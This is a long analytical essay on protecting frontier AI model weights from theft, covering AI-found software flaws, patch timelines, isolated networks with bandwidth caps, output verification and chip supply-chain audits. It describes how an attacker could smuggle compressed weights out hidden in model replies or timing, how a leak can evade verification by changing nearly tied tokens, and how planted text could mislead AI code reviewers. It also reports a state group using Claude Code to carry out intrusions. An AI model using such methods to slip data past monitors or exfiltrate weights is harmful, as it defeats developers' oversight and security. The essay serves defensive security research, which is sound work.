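The programmer Kiran Gopinathan later used AI agents to attack the new library with more than 100 million test inputs. The agents found no memory errors in the verified code. Outside that code, they found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run, and they crashed an unverified part of the library that reads archive files.

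### What a proof leaves out

The original seL4 proof had similar limits. It assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that the compiler correctly translated C into instructions for the processor. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but no proof about a program can guarantee that a factory built the chip as designed.

The specification can also leave out something important. Researchers had proved that the procedure by which a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network was secure, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke it by tricking devices into reinstalling an encryption key already in use, which let them read some of the traffic. The proofs correctly showed that the key stayed secret, but they didn't cover when a device should install it.

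A developer guarding model weights could make the same kind of mistake by proving that a server only ever sends out text of a permitted length, while overlooking an attacker who hides pieces of the weights in that text or in the timing of the replies. AI labor can help people look for such gaps, for instance by proposing attacks that a specification would allow. But the proof checker can't check whether a specification covers everything the developer cares about, so people still have to read it and decide. The specification for seL4 ran to thousands of lines, and a developer would need people who understand both the mathematics and the ways a spy might steal the weights.

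## Whether attackers gain as much from the same models

An AI model that can find a flaw in a developer's software can find the same flaw for an attacker. The developer stays ahead only if it finds the important flaws and installs fixes before attackers use them. Attackers also don't need a model built for hacking. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from the same general improvements that every other AI company is pursuing, so criminals and states may soon have similar models.

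### What favors the developer

A frontier developer can use its strongest model before anyone outside has it. The developer also owns much of its code and controls its servers, so it can scan new code before running it and turn off a flawed feature until a fix is ready.

The history of fuzzers, programs that feed software random inputs until something breaks, gives defenders some grounds for optimism. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) draw this comparison in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Attackers could use fuzzers too, but over time the tools came to favor defenders. The comparison may be too hopeful, because a fuzzer only finds the crash and a person must work out how to exploit it, whereas recent models can do both.

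### What favors the attacker

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, or a way in through an employee, supplier or building. A state also has a stock of zero-days from before AI could find them. Suppose a state holds 20 zero-days in software that a developer runs, and the developer's AI review has an 80 percent chance of finding each one. The review would find about 16 of them, but it would have only about a 1 percent chance of finding all 20. To have an even chance of finding them all, it would need about a 97 percent chance of finding each one.

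These stocks may now lose their value faster, because different people increasingly find the same flaws. *Expanding Transparency*, from Google, reports 15 times as many duplicate bug reports as in 2023. Some of that increase may reflect more people sending in reports, but states can no longer use a flaw once an outsider has reported it and Google has repaired it.

The developer also depends on software it didn't write, such as Linux on its servers and the browsers and chat programs its staff use. thezvi's *AI #192* mentions, without details, that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack workspace through flaws in third-party software. An AI system from the research firm Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products. After the flaw became public, attackers used it to break into organizations. Companies that relied on those products had to wait for BeyondTrust to write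 the patch.

### Attacks on a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures attack skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking over all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

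AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In April 2026 it finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten.

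With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be chance, since two equally good models would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished that range before. This makes a real improvement more likely.

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a real company's network. The attacker starts with access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to gain. The ranges have no active defenders or security software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

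Active defenders could make a large difference. Suppose they had a 5 percent chance of noticing and expelling the intruder at each of the 32 steps. The newer version's success rate would then fall from 60 percent to about 12 percent:

0.6 × 0.95^32 ≈ 12 percent

An attacker who knew about the monitoring would act more quietly, so the real drop might be smaller. Monitoring also limits repeated attempts, as with Shlegeris's spy, because the attacker can lose access after one failure.

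### The October exploit chains

AISI's designers deliberately put the weaknesses in their ranges, but the unreleased Anthropic model that found the 62 Chrome flaws worked on real software. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had turned flaws in Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux into five working attacks (Kumari, *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*). Modern browsers and operating systems have several layers of protection, so an attacker usually has to combine flaws to get through.

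Of the 62 Chrome flaws, 21 could compromise the part of Chrome that displays pages, and 13 could help an attacker escape the sandbox, the isolated area that limits what a malicious web page can do. The attack needed only four flaws, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026).

The five attacks differ in how much they would help someone steal weights. The Linux attack is the most worrying because it gave full control of a server over the network without a password, but it worked only on servers running a particular networking feature. A developer that didn't need the feature could block the attack by turning the feature off. The Chrome and Safari attacks might give a spy a foothold on an employee's computer, or access to accounts the employee was logged in to. The Android attack required physical access to the stolen phone, and the Windows attack could only crash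 a machine.

Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly reproduced the work. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* points out that the company published the results itself and that the model isn't available to others. Anthropic also didn't name the model or describe every stage of the work, so readers can't tell how much humans contributed, as TuttoTech's *Anthropic* (2026) notes.

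The evidence that the flaws were real is better. In its notes for Chrome 156, released on October 20, Google credited Anthropic researchers "assisted by Claude" with finding several flaws, according to IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic Claude trova e concatena exploit reali*. Apple also credited Anthropic and Claude with finding the Safari flaw. The Android case is less clear because The Hacker News couldn't find the fix in public records.

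### How a patch helps attackers

When a company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Security specialists call a publicly known flaw like this an N-day. In a 2020 study by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days, which gave most users time to update.

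*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much faster Anthropic's models could turn published patches into exploits. Given 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs programs on web pages, Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla released these fixes to users a median of 19 days after publishing them in its code.

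The model also produced eight exploits from 21 Windows kernel patches, at an average cost of about $2,000. Each exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of a company's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11.

The tests left out much of a real attack. The Firefox exploits worked against one component without the rest of the browser's protections, and the Windows exploits required an attacker who could already run programs on the machine. But the results suggest that a developer should install patches within hours, including those that seem unimportant. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview found a way to trigger 13 of those.

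Some delays are outside the developer's control. After the main version of Linux is repaired, the many distributions that companies install still have to adopt the repair. Willis (2025), of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, was concerned about this upstream gap, in which a repair exists but dependent products haven't shipped it. With the October Linux flaw, for example, some distributions were further along with the repair than others when Anthropic published its report.

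### Shorter deadlines for repairs

People who find flaws in other companies' software usually set a date after which they will publish the details. The deadline pressures the company to write a patch. Project Zero and Anthropic shortened their deadlines in November 2026, partly because of the growing risk that others would find the same flaws.

Project Zero used to give companies 90 days to write a patch, and users another 30 to install it, before publishing a flaw's details. It has dropped the extra 30 days and will shorten the 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team now assumes attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as a patch appears, which it calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior." On that assumption, waiting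 to publish the details does little to protect users.

Anthropic currently allows 90 days for the flaws it reports. For those it reports from January 1, 2027, it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

But if a company misses a disclosure deadline, attackers can read about a flaw that is still unpatched. Companies warned Project Zero that a sudden change to the deadline could have this effect, and that some might stop trying to meet the deadlines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects maintainers to burn out and give up.

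Maintainers' workload makes this a serious concern. Reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day, and most are now correct, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic has also given maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed its 90-day limit. Maintainers who can't meet a 90-day deadline will probably struggle even more with a 30-day one.

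### The head start as a timeline

The time a developer has for all this depends on how soon attackers get an equally good model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that delay for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026, it found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

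A gap of this size leaves attackers with quite capable tools. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks roughly 35 to 55 percent as long as those the leading model can handle. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on AISI's shorter tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which produced one working exploit from the 18 Firefox patches. A free model might therefore occasionally turn a patch into an attack.

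The lag could be longer for the strongest models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would have matched it between early August and early November. But AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. The Decoder reported that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models at attack tasks.

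Whether the developer finishes in time is a simple subtraction:

spare time = head start − (time to find + time to report + time to patch + time to install)

Suppose the developer first uses a new model on day 0, and attackers get an equal one on either day 120 or day 210. The developer's AI finds a flaw by day 30. If the flaw is in the developer's own code, staff repair it by day 50, which fits the pace at which users of Anthropic's code scanner have repaired their own code. If the flaw is in another company's product, staff need until day 90 to confirm and report it. The other company then takes until the deadline to write a patch, and the developer takes 10 days to install it.

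| Where the flaw is | Repair in place | If attackers catch up on day 120 | If attackers catch up on day 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own code | Day 50 | 70 days early | 160 days early |
| Another company's product, 90-day deadline | Day 190 | 70 days late | 20 days early |
| Another company's product, 30-day deadline | Day 130 | 10 days late | 80 days early |
| The same, but reported on day 30 | Day 70 | 50 days early | 140 days early |

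The working times are invented, but they show why shorter deadlines may not be enough. A deadline starts only when someone reports the flaw. Most of the possible flaws that Anthropic's models have flagged in open-source software are still waiting for human review, and Anthropic's deadlines don't cover them until they have been reviewed. In the example, clearing that backlog saves as much time as cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30.

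With open-source software, a developer can avoid some of the wait by patching its own copy. It then has to maintain that copy and check that the patch doesn't break anything, but AI labor can help with both. The developer can't patch a product this way if it doesn't have the code.

A developer can also lengthen its head start by using a model internally before releasing it. AISI measures the lag from one release to another, so two months of private use would add about 60 days to every margin in the table. The developer gains this extra time only if the attacker has to wait for a public model.

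### States that don't have to wait

A state can rent a model from its developer, often through false accounts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people made a few important decisions. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

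Anthropic's account of the campaign is direct evidence of a state using AI in real intrusions, but Anthropic sold the model, and outside security researchers complained that it hadn't published technical traces they could check. Anthropic could see the campaign because it ran on Anthropic's service. A state that used an open-weight model on its own machines would leave no record with an American company, so public cases probably understate how much states use AI.

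Attackers are also building their own tools. In November 2026, Google's threat researchers reported an exposed server containing a system they called exploit_agent, built to research flaws and turn them into attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's account doesn't link it to any state.

AISI's lag is weak evidence of how far behind a state with a strong private model would be. A national laboratory might have a better model than any its country's companies have released, and outsiders couldn't test it. If the state's model were only a month behind the developer's, every repair in the table would come too late.

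A stolen model could remove the developer's head start. If a state copied the weights on the day training ended, it could start looking for flaws on the same day as the developer. The developer would still have the advantage in new internal code, which it could scan before an attacker could reach it. In Linux and other open-source programs, both sides would search the same code with the same model.

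So the developer's head start and the security of its weights depend on each other. The developer can partly reduce this dependence if, before training ends, it uses its previous model to harden the systems that will hold the next one. Any flaws that only the new model can find would still be there when training ends, so the developer would have a good reason to use the new model first on the software around that model's weights.

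## Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data

A developer can't count on fixing every flaw before an attacker finds one, so some defenses have to work after a break-in. The size of the weights helps, because an attacker who controls a machine running a leading model still has to move terabytes of data out of the building. A spy who gets into an email server, by contrast, can copy the important messages in seconds. In 2024, Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that their size might make weights much easier to secure than most files. If a data center's only outgoing connection can carry 100 gigabytes a day, an attacker can't send more than that over it, no matter how much of the software they control.

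### The network in the draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues propose one protected network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 Network, is where the developer builds, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models. It isn't connected to the internet or any other outside network. It can span several sites, including offices, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose it.

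The SL5 Network contains one or more Weight Enclaves. Each is an isolated part of the network, in a single facility, that holds the systems that need direct access to the weights. These systems train the model, fine-tune it, run it or examine its inner workings. Less sensitive models and most other research tools stay outside. Enclaves at different sites can't connect directly to each other.

Only approved code can run in an enclave. The developer tests and cryptographically signs each program, and the AI chips run only signed programs. The draft also bans interactive coding (typing a few lines and running them immediately) inside enclaves. AI systems that write and run their own experiments do so outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges.

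A hardware device caps how fast data can leave each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to prevent theft even if every other measure fails and nobody notices the attack. A thief who got the weights past the cap would still be on a network with no outside connections.

The developer still has to bring in data, such as training text and new software. The draft requires a physically separate staging area where programs screen this material and people review anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues say the best screening available can't stop sophisticated attackers. Malicious text might plant a backdoor in a model or fool an AI that reviews code, but it couldn't make data leave faster than the hardware allows.

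### Anthropic's version

Before the draft existed, Anthropic had already put "preliminary" controls on data leaving the environments that hold its weights, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company called these controls more experimental than its other measures, many of which were standard practice elsewhere.

Anthropic wanted its controls to slow a thief enough that its security systems could notice unusual traffic and block it, while Thiergart and colleagues want the cap in the SL5 draft to be so low that the theft would take too long even if nobody noticed. Anthropic expected to reach limits that would make undetected theft very difficult, but only over time. ASL-3 wasn't meant to stop targeted state attacks. Anthropic reported that setting limits had an early benefit because it forced the company to learn what data was leaving its systems and why.

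Anthropic also said in 2025 that it might eventually have to move its weights to isolated networks, and that the bandwidth controls were a step toward that. Its October 2026 roadmap describes progress on isolation but doesn't mention bandwidth controls. Neither document gives the bandwidth limits, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

### What a cap achieves

The minimum time for a theft over the network is the size of the weights divided by the rate at which data can leave. Take an invented model with 2 terabytes of weights and a cap of 1 megabyte a second:

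2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte a second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

The size is realistic. A commenter on *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights*, a 2026 LessWrong post, estimated that leading models take up 1 to 10 terabytes.

But a thief may be able to shrink the file before sending it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) found that weights can be compressed about 16-fold if the thief doesn't need the compressed copy to run efficiently and can use computing power to restore it later. Developers also compress models, but usually no more than fourfold, because they want to run the smaller version directly. The table applies a 16-fold reduction to the example.

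| Rate at which data can leave | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Shrunken copy (125 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 megabytes a second | 5.8 days | 9 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 35 hours |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years | 145 days |

A cap on outgoing data that seemed to give the developer three weeks gives it only a day and a half. The developer has to lower the cap 100-fold to extend that to months.

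The evidence for 16-fold compression comes from a small model with 1.5 billion weights, whose score on a standard knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. The reported reduction was from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which is closer to 14-fold. At roughly tenfold compression, the score of a model with 7 billion weights fell much further, from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, although Brown and colleagues put much less effort into restoring it. They think larger models may be easier to compress, perhaps to a hundredth of their size or less, but they didn't fully test the large models behind this estimate. If they are right, an attacker could send out the weights in only 23 days, even under the 10-kilobyte cap.

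Compression also helps the thief less if the developer has already compressed the weights. If the 2-terabyte file stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, compressing the weights to about 1 bit each makes the file only four times smaller, and stealing it at 1 megabyte a second takes nearly six days. Brown and colleagues tried training a model to make its weights harder to compress, but this raised the difficulty by only 3 to 10 percent.

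The extra time helps mainly if someone is monitoring for theft. With a 2 percent chance of catching the thief on any given day, a 35-hour theft would succeed about 97 percent of the time and a 145-day theft about 5 percent. If the daily chance were 0.1 percent, as Brown and colleagues assumed in their calculations, the 145-day theft would still succeed about 86 percent of the time. The delay would then help mainly if the model was out of date by the time the thief had all of it.

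The cap also has to apply to the total traffic on all lines out of the enclave. If 1,000 servers could each send 10 kilobytes a second, a thief could extract the shrunken copy in under four hours. Extra enclaves cause a similar problem, because a thief who had broken into five that held the same weights could take a fifth from each and finish in 29 days instead of 145.

A bandwidth cap does little to protect algorithmic insights. At 10 kilobytes a second, an attacker could send out 4 megabytes of research code, or roughly 100,000 lines, in less than seven minutes. The SL5 draft relies on the outer network to protect such code. The cap also can't stop an employee from carrying weights out by hand, and the shrunken copy would fit on a memory card.

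### Why serving customers is harder

A developer can't set the cap below the amount of data it needs to send. A service that writes a million tokens a second sends out about 4 megabytes a second, at roughly four bytes per token. A thief who could replace all of that text with weights would have the shrunken copy in nine hours. Hiding the copy in normal-looking replies would stretch the theft to about three and a half days if a tenth of the traffic could carry hidden data, as Brown and colleagues assume.

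Real services may send much more. The LessWrong commenter estimated that a single data center sends out 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day, or about 12 to 116 megabytes a second. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who gets one image a day along with text receives about 50 times as much data as a user who gets only text, and that 30 minutes of speech raises that to about 1,000 times. They suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound, so the language model's line only has to carry text.

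Greenblatt's proposal was meant for commercial services too. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of his post says the method assumes that a developer's total outgoing data is about as large as its best model's weights, and calls this reasonably likely. Limiting outgoing data to that amount may have been enough when a thief had to send the full file, but 16-fold compression makes it a much weaker defense.

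*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) also proposes compressing the developer's replies before they leave, so that the cap can be lower. If replies shrank to a quarter of their size, the million-token service could work with a cap of 1 megabyte a second, which is still 100 times the rate at which stealing the weights would take 145 days.

A cap on outgoing data suits internal research better, because the developer decides what has to leave the enclave. A model can work on a problem for hours and send out one page of conclusions. Under a cap of 10 kilobytes a second, an enclave could still send out about 2,500 tokens a second, far more than a research team could read.

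### Checking that outputs are genuine

The developer can also check replies to customers for hidden data. A language model scores every possible next token. In one common method, the software then adds random numbers to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the developer can record. A trusted second machine with the same weights, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens. If a thief has changed some tokens in the reply to carry pieces of the weights, the two versions will differ.

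Honest replies differ a little too, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, which can change the token a model picks when two are nearly tied. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found mismatches in 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens from four open-weight models. Depending on the model, between 41 and 87 percent of honest replies had at least one mismatch, so a developer can't treat every mismatch as theft.

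An earlier study, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025), estimated how likely it was that ordinary rounding had caused each mismatch. On a model with 30 billion weights, this method limited hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of what an attacker could otherwise send, an upper limit that allows for a very capable attacker. At that rate, stealing 1 terabyte of weights through 1 terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the attacker could also shrink the weights 16-fold, the 200 days would fall to less than two weeks.

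These checks take fairly little compute. The second machine can read a finished reply all at once, which is typically three to ten times faster than writing it token by token. It also needs to check only a sample of replies. If a thief has altered 1 percent of replies, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten altered ones.

It is harder to decide when the evidence justifies an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues classified individual tokens as safe, suspicious or dangerous, but left developers to decide how to combine these results over time. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues sounded an alarm at the first dangerous token, they got false alarms on nearly every stream of 250 honest replies. This rule also missed every theft by an attacker who didn't know the seed.

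Their own test adds up weak evidence from many replies and keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1 percent, however long it runs. In simulations it caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and never raised a false alarm. The 1 percent limit holds only while the prompts, model and software stay similar to those the developer used to set up the test. A commercial service that changes often would have to keep recalibrating it.

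An attacker who knows the seed can hide data by changing only tokens that were nearly tied, where mismatches are common even without an attack. On one model, the new test caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token after about 85 replies. On another, it missed a leak of 0.030 bits per token through all 250 replies. In the million-token service, a leak that slow would carry about 4 kilobytes a second, so stealing the shrunken copy would take just over a year. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in only about 8,400 tokens. The method therefore protects weights much better than the keys and passwords that might give a thief another way in.

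Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its working service come from a specific set of weights. It renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it thinks there are several ways to get high assurance. While building the prototype, Anthropic also began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic to detect changes to the tokens. It has already found one very rare but harmless fault this way.

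This goes beyond a laboratory demonstration, but Anthropic doesn't say how small a leak the prototype can detect or how often it raises false alarms. The published tests used models with at most 32 billion weights. Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both studies. Developers have other reasons to adopt the technique. It can reveal software faults and, according to FAR.AI's page for its *AViD Workshop 2026*, could show auditors whether a company is running the same model they tested.

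### What AI labor adds

AI labor can reduce how much code and data the design has to allow, though it can't reduce a link's physical capacity. AI agents could replace the general-purpose operating system with a small core that only loads the weights, runs the calculations and returns the results. Proving a 20,000-line core correct would take about 25 person-years at seL4's rate. The chips would still need their own protections for weights in use. Developers haven't published an example of AI rebuilding the systems around their weights in this way.

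AI can also reduce the amount of data that has to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its replies, combining results and extracting only what people need. The strongest model could also write a short plan for an experiment and leave the details to weaker models outside the enclave. The developer doesn't have to trust the AI that writes the summaries as much as it would an AI guard, because if an attacker took over the summarizer and hid pieces of the weights in its reports, the cap on outgoing data would still limit how much got out.

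### The cost to research

Isolation makes it hard to train one model at several sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates. Some methods do this much less often. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes one, DiLoCo, in which groups of chips train separately and synchronize only every 100 steps or so. But each update can be about as large as the weights. Sending one 2-terabyte update a day takes an average of 23 megabytes a second, and a line that fast could also carry the full weights out in a day.

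The SL5 draft therefore requires developers to use encrypted disks to move any data above the cap. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could, for example, exchange disks once a day during some kinds of training. They acknowledge that the rule might make multi-site training infeasible and ask for evidence on whether long-distance network links could be secure enough to replace the disks.

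Research inside the enclave would slow down too. An interpretability researcher might revise a program 20 times a day. If testing and signing each version took 30 minutes, the researcher would spend ten hours waiting. AI reviewers that took three minutes per version would cut the wait to one hour, but attackers would have a reason to write code that gets past them. Anthropic's roadmap gives no results from the company's own tests of this slowdown.

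Pressure to raise the cap may grow as AI does more of the research. If 100,000 copies of a model each wrote 50 tokens a second, they would produce about 20 megabytes of text a second. With a cap of 10 kilobytes a second, only one token in 2,000 could leave the enclave. That might be enough for final reports, but the copies would also need to send out code for experiments, which run outside the enclave under the draft. Thiergart and colleagues say a developer will need other controls if its necessary outputs aren't much smaller than its weights. Raising the cap to 1 megabyte a second would let out one token in 20, but it would also let a thief take the shrunken weights in a day and a half.

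## Auditing chips, firmware and suppliers

A cap on outgoing data works only if the device enforcing it does what its maker says it does. Developers buy most of their hardware from other companies, and a state that tampered with it in transit could bypass an otherwise well-built defense. AI labor can help check this hardware when the work consists of reading files, but inspecting the physical device requires a person with the right equipment and often the maker's permission.

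### How an accelerator reaches the data center

Developers run their models on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications at once. Engineers first describe the chip in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what its circuits do at each clock tick. Software turns this code into a layout, a file that gives the position of every component. Most design companies have no factory, so they send the layout to a foundry, which uses it to make masks (a kind of stencil) for printing the circuits on silicon. A packaging plant joins the silicon to memory chips. The chip maker adds firmware, a server company mounts the package on a board with other suppliers' parts, and a carrier delivers the server.

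| Stage | Where a state could tamper | What AI labor can do with files | What needs the object or someone's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Through an employee, a design tool or a bought-in block of code | Review the RTL | Getting the RTL, which most makers keep secret |
| Fabrication | In the layout or the masks | Compare images of the chip with the layout | Getting the layout, opening a chip and photographing it |
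| Packaging | By adding or swapping a component | Compare scans with the drawings | X-raying or opening packages |
| Firmware | In the source code, or where the maker builds and signs updates | Review the source code or the finished program | Getting the source code, and reading what a device really runs |
| Server assembly | By swapping parts or firmware | Check parts lists and trace suppliers' owners | Inspecting boards |
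| Shipping | By opening a crate on the way | Look for odd delays in shipping records | Checking seals and comparing the delivery with a trusted unit |

Devices other than accelerators need checking too. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a developer also has to trust its network cards, switches and all their firmware. Each server has a management controller, a small computer that lets staff restart and update the machine remotely. An attacker who takes over this management system may be able to spread across a whole cluster.

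Thiergart and colleagues recommend that developers keep an inventory of their most critical suppliers, reassess those suppliers continually, and pass the same requirements down to the suppliers' own contractors. AI labor is well suited to the paperwork, since it could read thousands of company registrations overnight and notice that two apparently unrelated suppliers share a director. But it can't find an owner who appears in no record, and a chip maker may refuse to say who supplies its parts.

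### Reviewing chip code and firmware

*Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of AI on this kind of code. In it, AI agents reviewed three open-source roots of trust, the components that a machine's other checks depend on. A flaw in one can be permanent, because nobody can change the chip's circuits or its first startup program after fabrication.

Many of these flaws never cause a crash. In one earlier case, firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was authorized to send them. The code also contains steps that look redundant but are deliberate, such as checking a value twice in case an attacker disturbs the chip's power during one of the checks. A reviewer who doesn't know the design will report the second check as a mistake and overlook places where a second check is missing.

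Mjolnir gives every agent a short description of what the chip must protect and from whom. Some agents read one file each and report possible flaws. A skeptical agent then tries to dismiss each report, and another writes a test that triggers the flaw in the project's own simulator or test software.

The system scanned five code bases once each, about 60,000 lines in total, and reported 29 problems. The projects' maintainers confirmed 27 of them as new security flaws. These scans cost about $407, or $15 per confirmed flaw. Repeated scans of a sixth code base with three models led to another 37 confirmed reports, some of which describe the same flaw.

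Mjolnir also missed many flaws. MacDonald and colleagues scanned an old version of one project that contained 34 flaws its maintainers had since fixed. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Mjolnir found 17 of them, while the best simple agent using the same model found 12. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Mjolnir reported only ten, because the skeptical agent wrongly dismissed eight of the 18 that the first readers had noticed. Seven of the 34 flaws were missing protections, such as a failure to erase secrets after use, and neither model's final reports included any of them.

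The 27 confirmations also depend on judgment. Several maintainers of the sixth code base labeled the same reports and agreed only 51 percent of the time. They mostly disagreed about whether a missing protection counts as a flaw when nobody can exploit it by itself. The researchers settled those disputes themselves. None of the tests ran on a real chip.

False alarms are a bigger problem for models that review chip code without such help. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 language models on 114 pairs of small circuit modules, with one correct and one faulty module in each pair, shown one module at a time. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5 percent of the faulty modules, but all 12 wrongly rejected some correct ones, at rates from 2 to 59 percent.

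If a spy altered one module on a chip with 10,000, the model with the lowest false-alarm rate in the test would wrongly flag about 180 modules, and the model with the highest would wrongly flag nearly 5,900. Asking the same model five times and taking a majority vote didn't help, because it usually repeated its mistakes. In the Mjolnir tests, by contrast, 16 of the 25 issues found across five scans appeared in only one scan. Repeated runs may therefore be more useful for finding possible flaws than for judging whether they are real.

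Almost all the faults in these two studies were accidents, whereas a spy would try to make a change look normal. Mahmud found some evidence that faults that look normal are harder to catch. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 chances to catch a natural mistake, but only 9 of 504 chances to catch a single crude change that software had made to correct code.

Researchers have also trained detectors for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip. *TrojanLoC* (2025) reports F1 scores, which fall with both misses and false alarms, of 0.99 out of 1 for identifying altered modules and 0.92 for finding the altered lines. But the test used a dataset built for the project with four families of Trojan, and a state could design a new kind. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a system that kept reworking its Trojans until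 83 percent of them escaped detection. That system targeted an older type of detector that represents a chip as a graph of connected parts, so the result doesn't show that TrojanLoC would fail as often.

A hostile supplier could also put text in its code to mislead an AI reviewer. MacDonald and colleagues assume nobody has done this and say human reviewers should watch for it. The survey adds that language models don't yet understand how chips from several vendors fit together in one package, which is how companies now build large accelerators.

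### Comparing a finished chip with its design

Even a perfect review of the code can't show that the foundry built the same design. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person with access to the files could swap a few of a chip's standard cells, the ready-made blocks that carry out simple logical operations. The foundry would then print the altered design without doing anything unusual.

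In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues tested whether inspectors could find such changes, using four chips from different manufacturing generations, which the industry names by a length in nanometers (smaller is newer). A red team couldn't alter the finished chips, so it altered the design files instead, creating 40 small mismatches between the files and the chips. The blue team, which didn't know what to look for or where, ground and etched the chips down, took thousands of electron microscope images and used software to compare each cell with the files.

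The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, according to Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. All three misses were on the newest chip. Dorschel and colleagues later tried another method on the same images, which compares the positions of the vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. The table gives the results for the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another.

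| Generation | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometers | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nanometers | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nanometers | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nanometers | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

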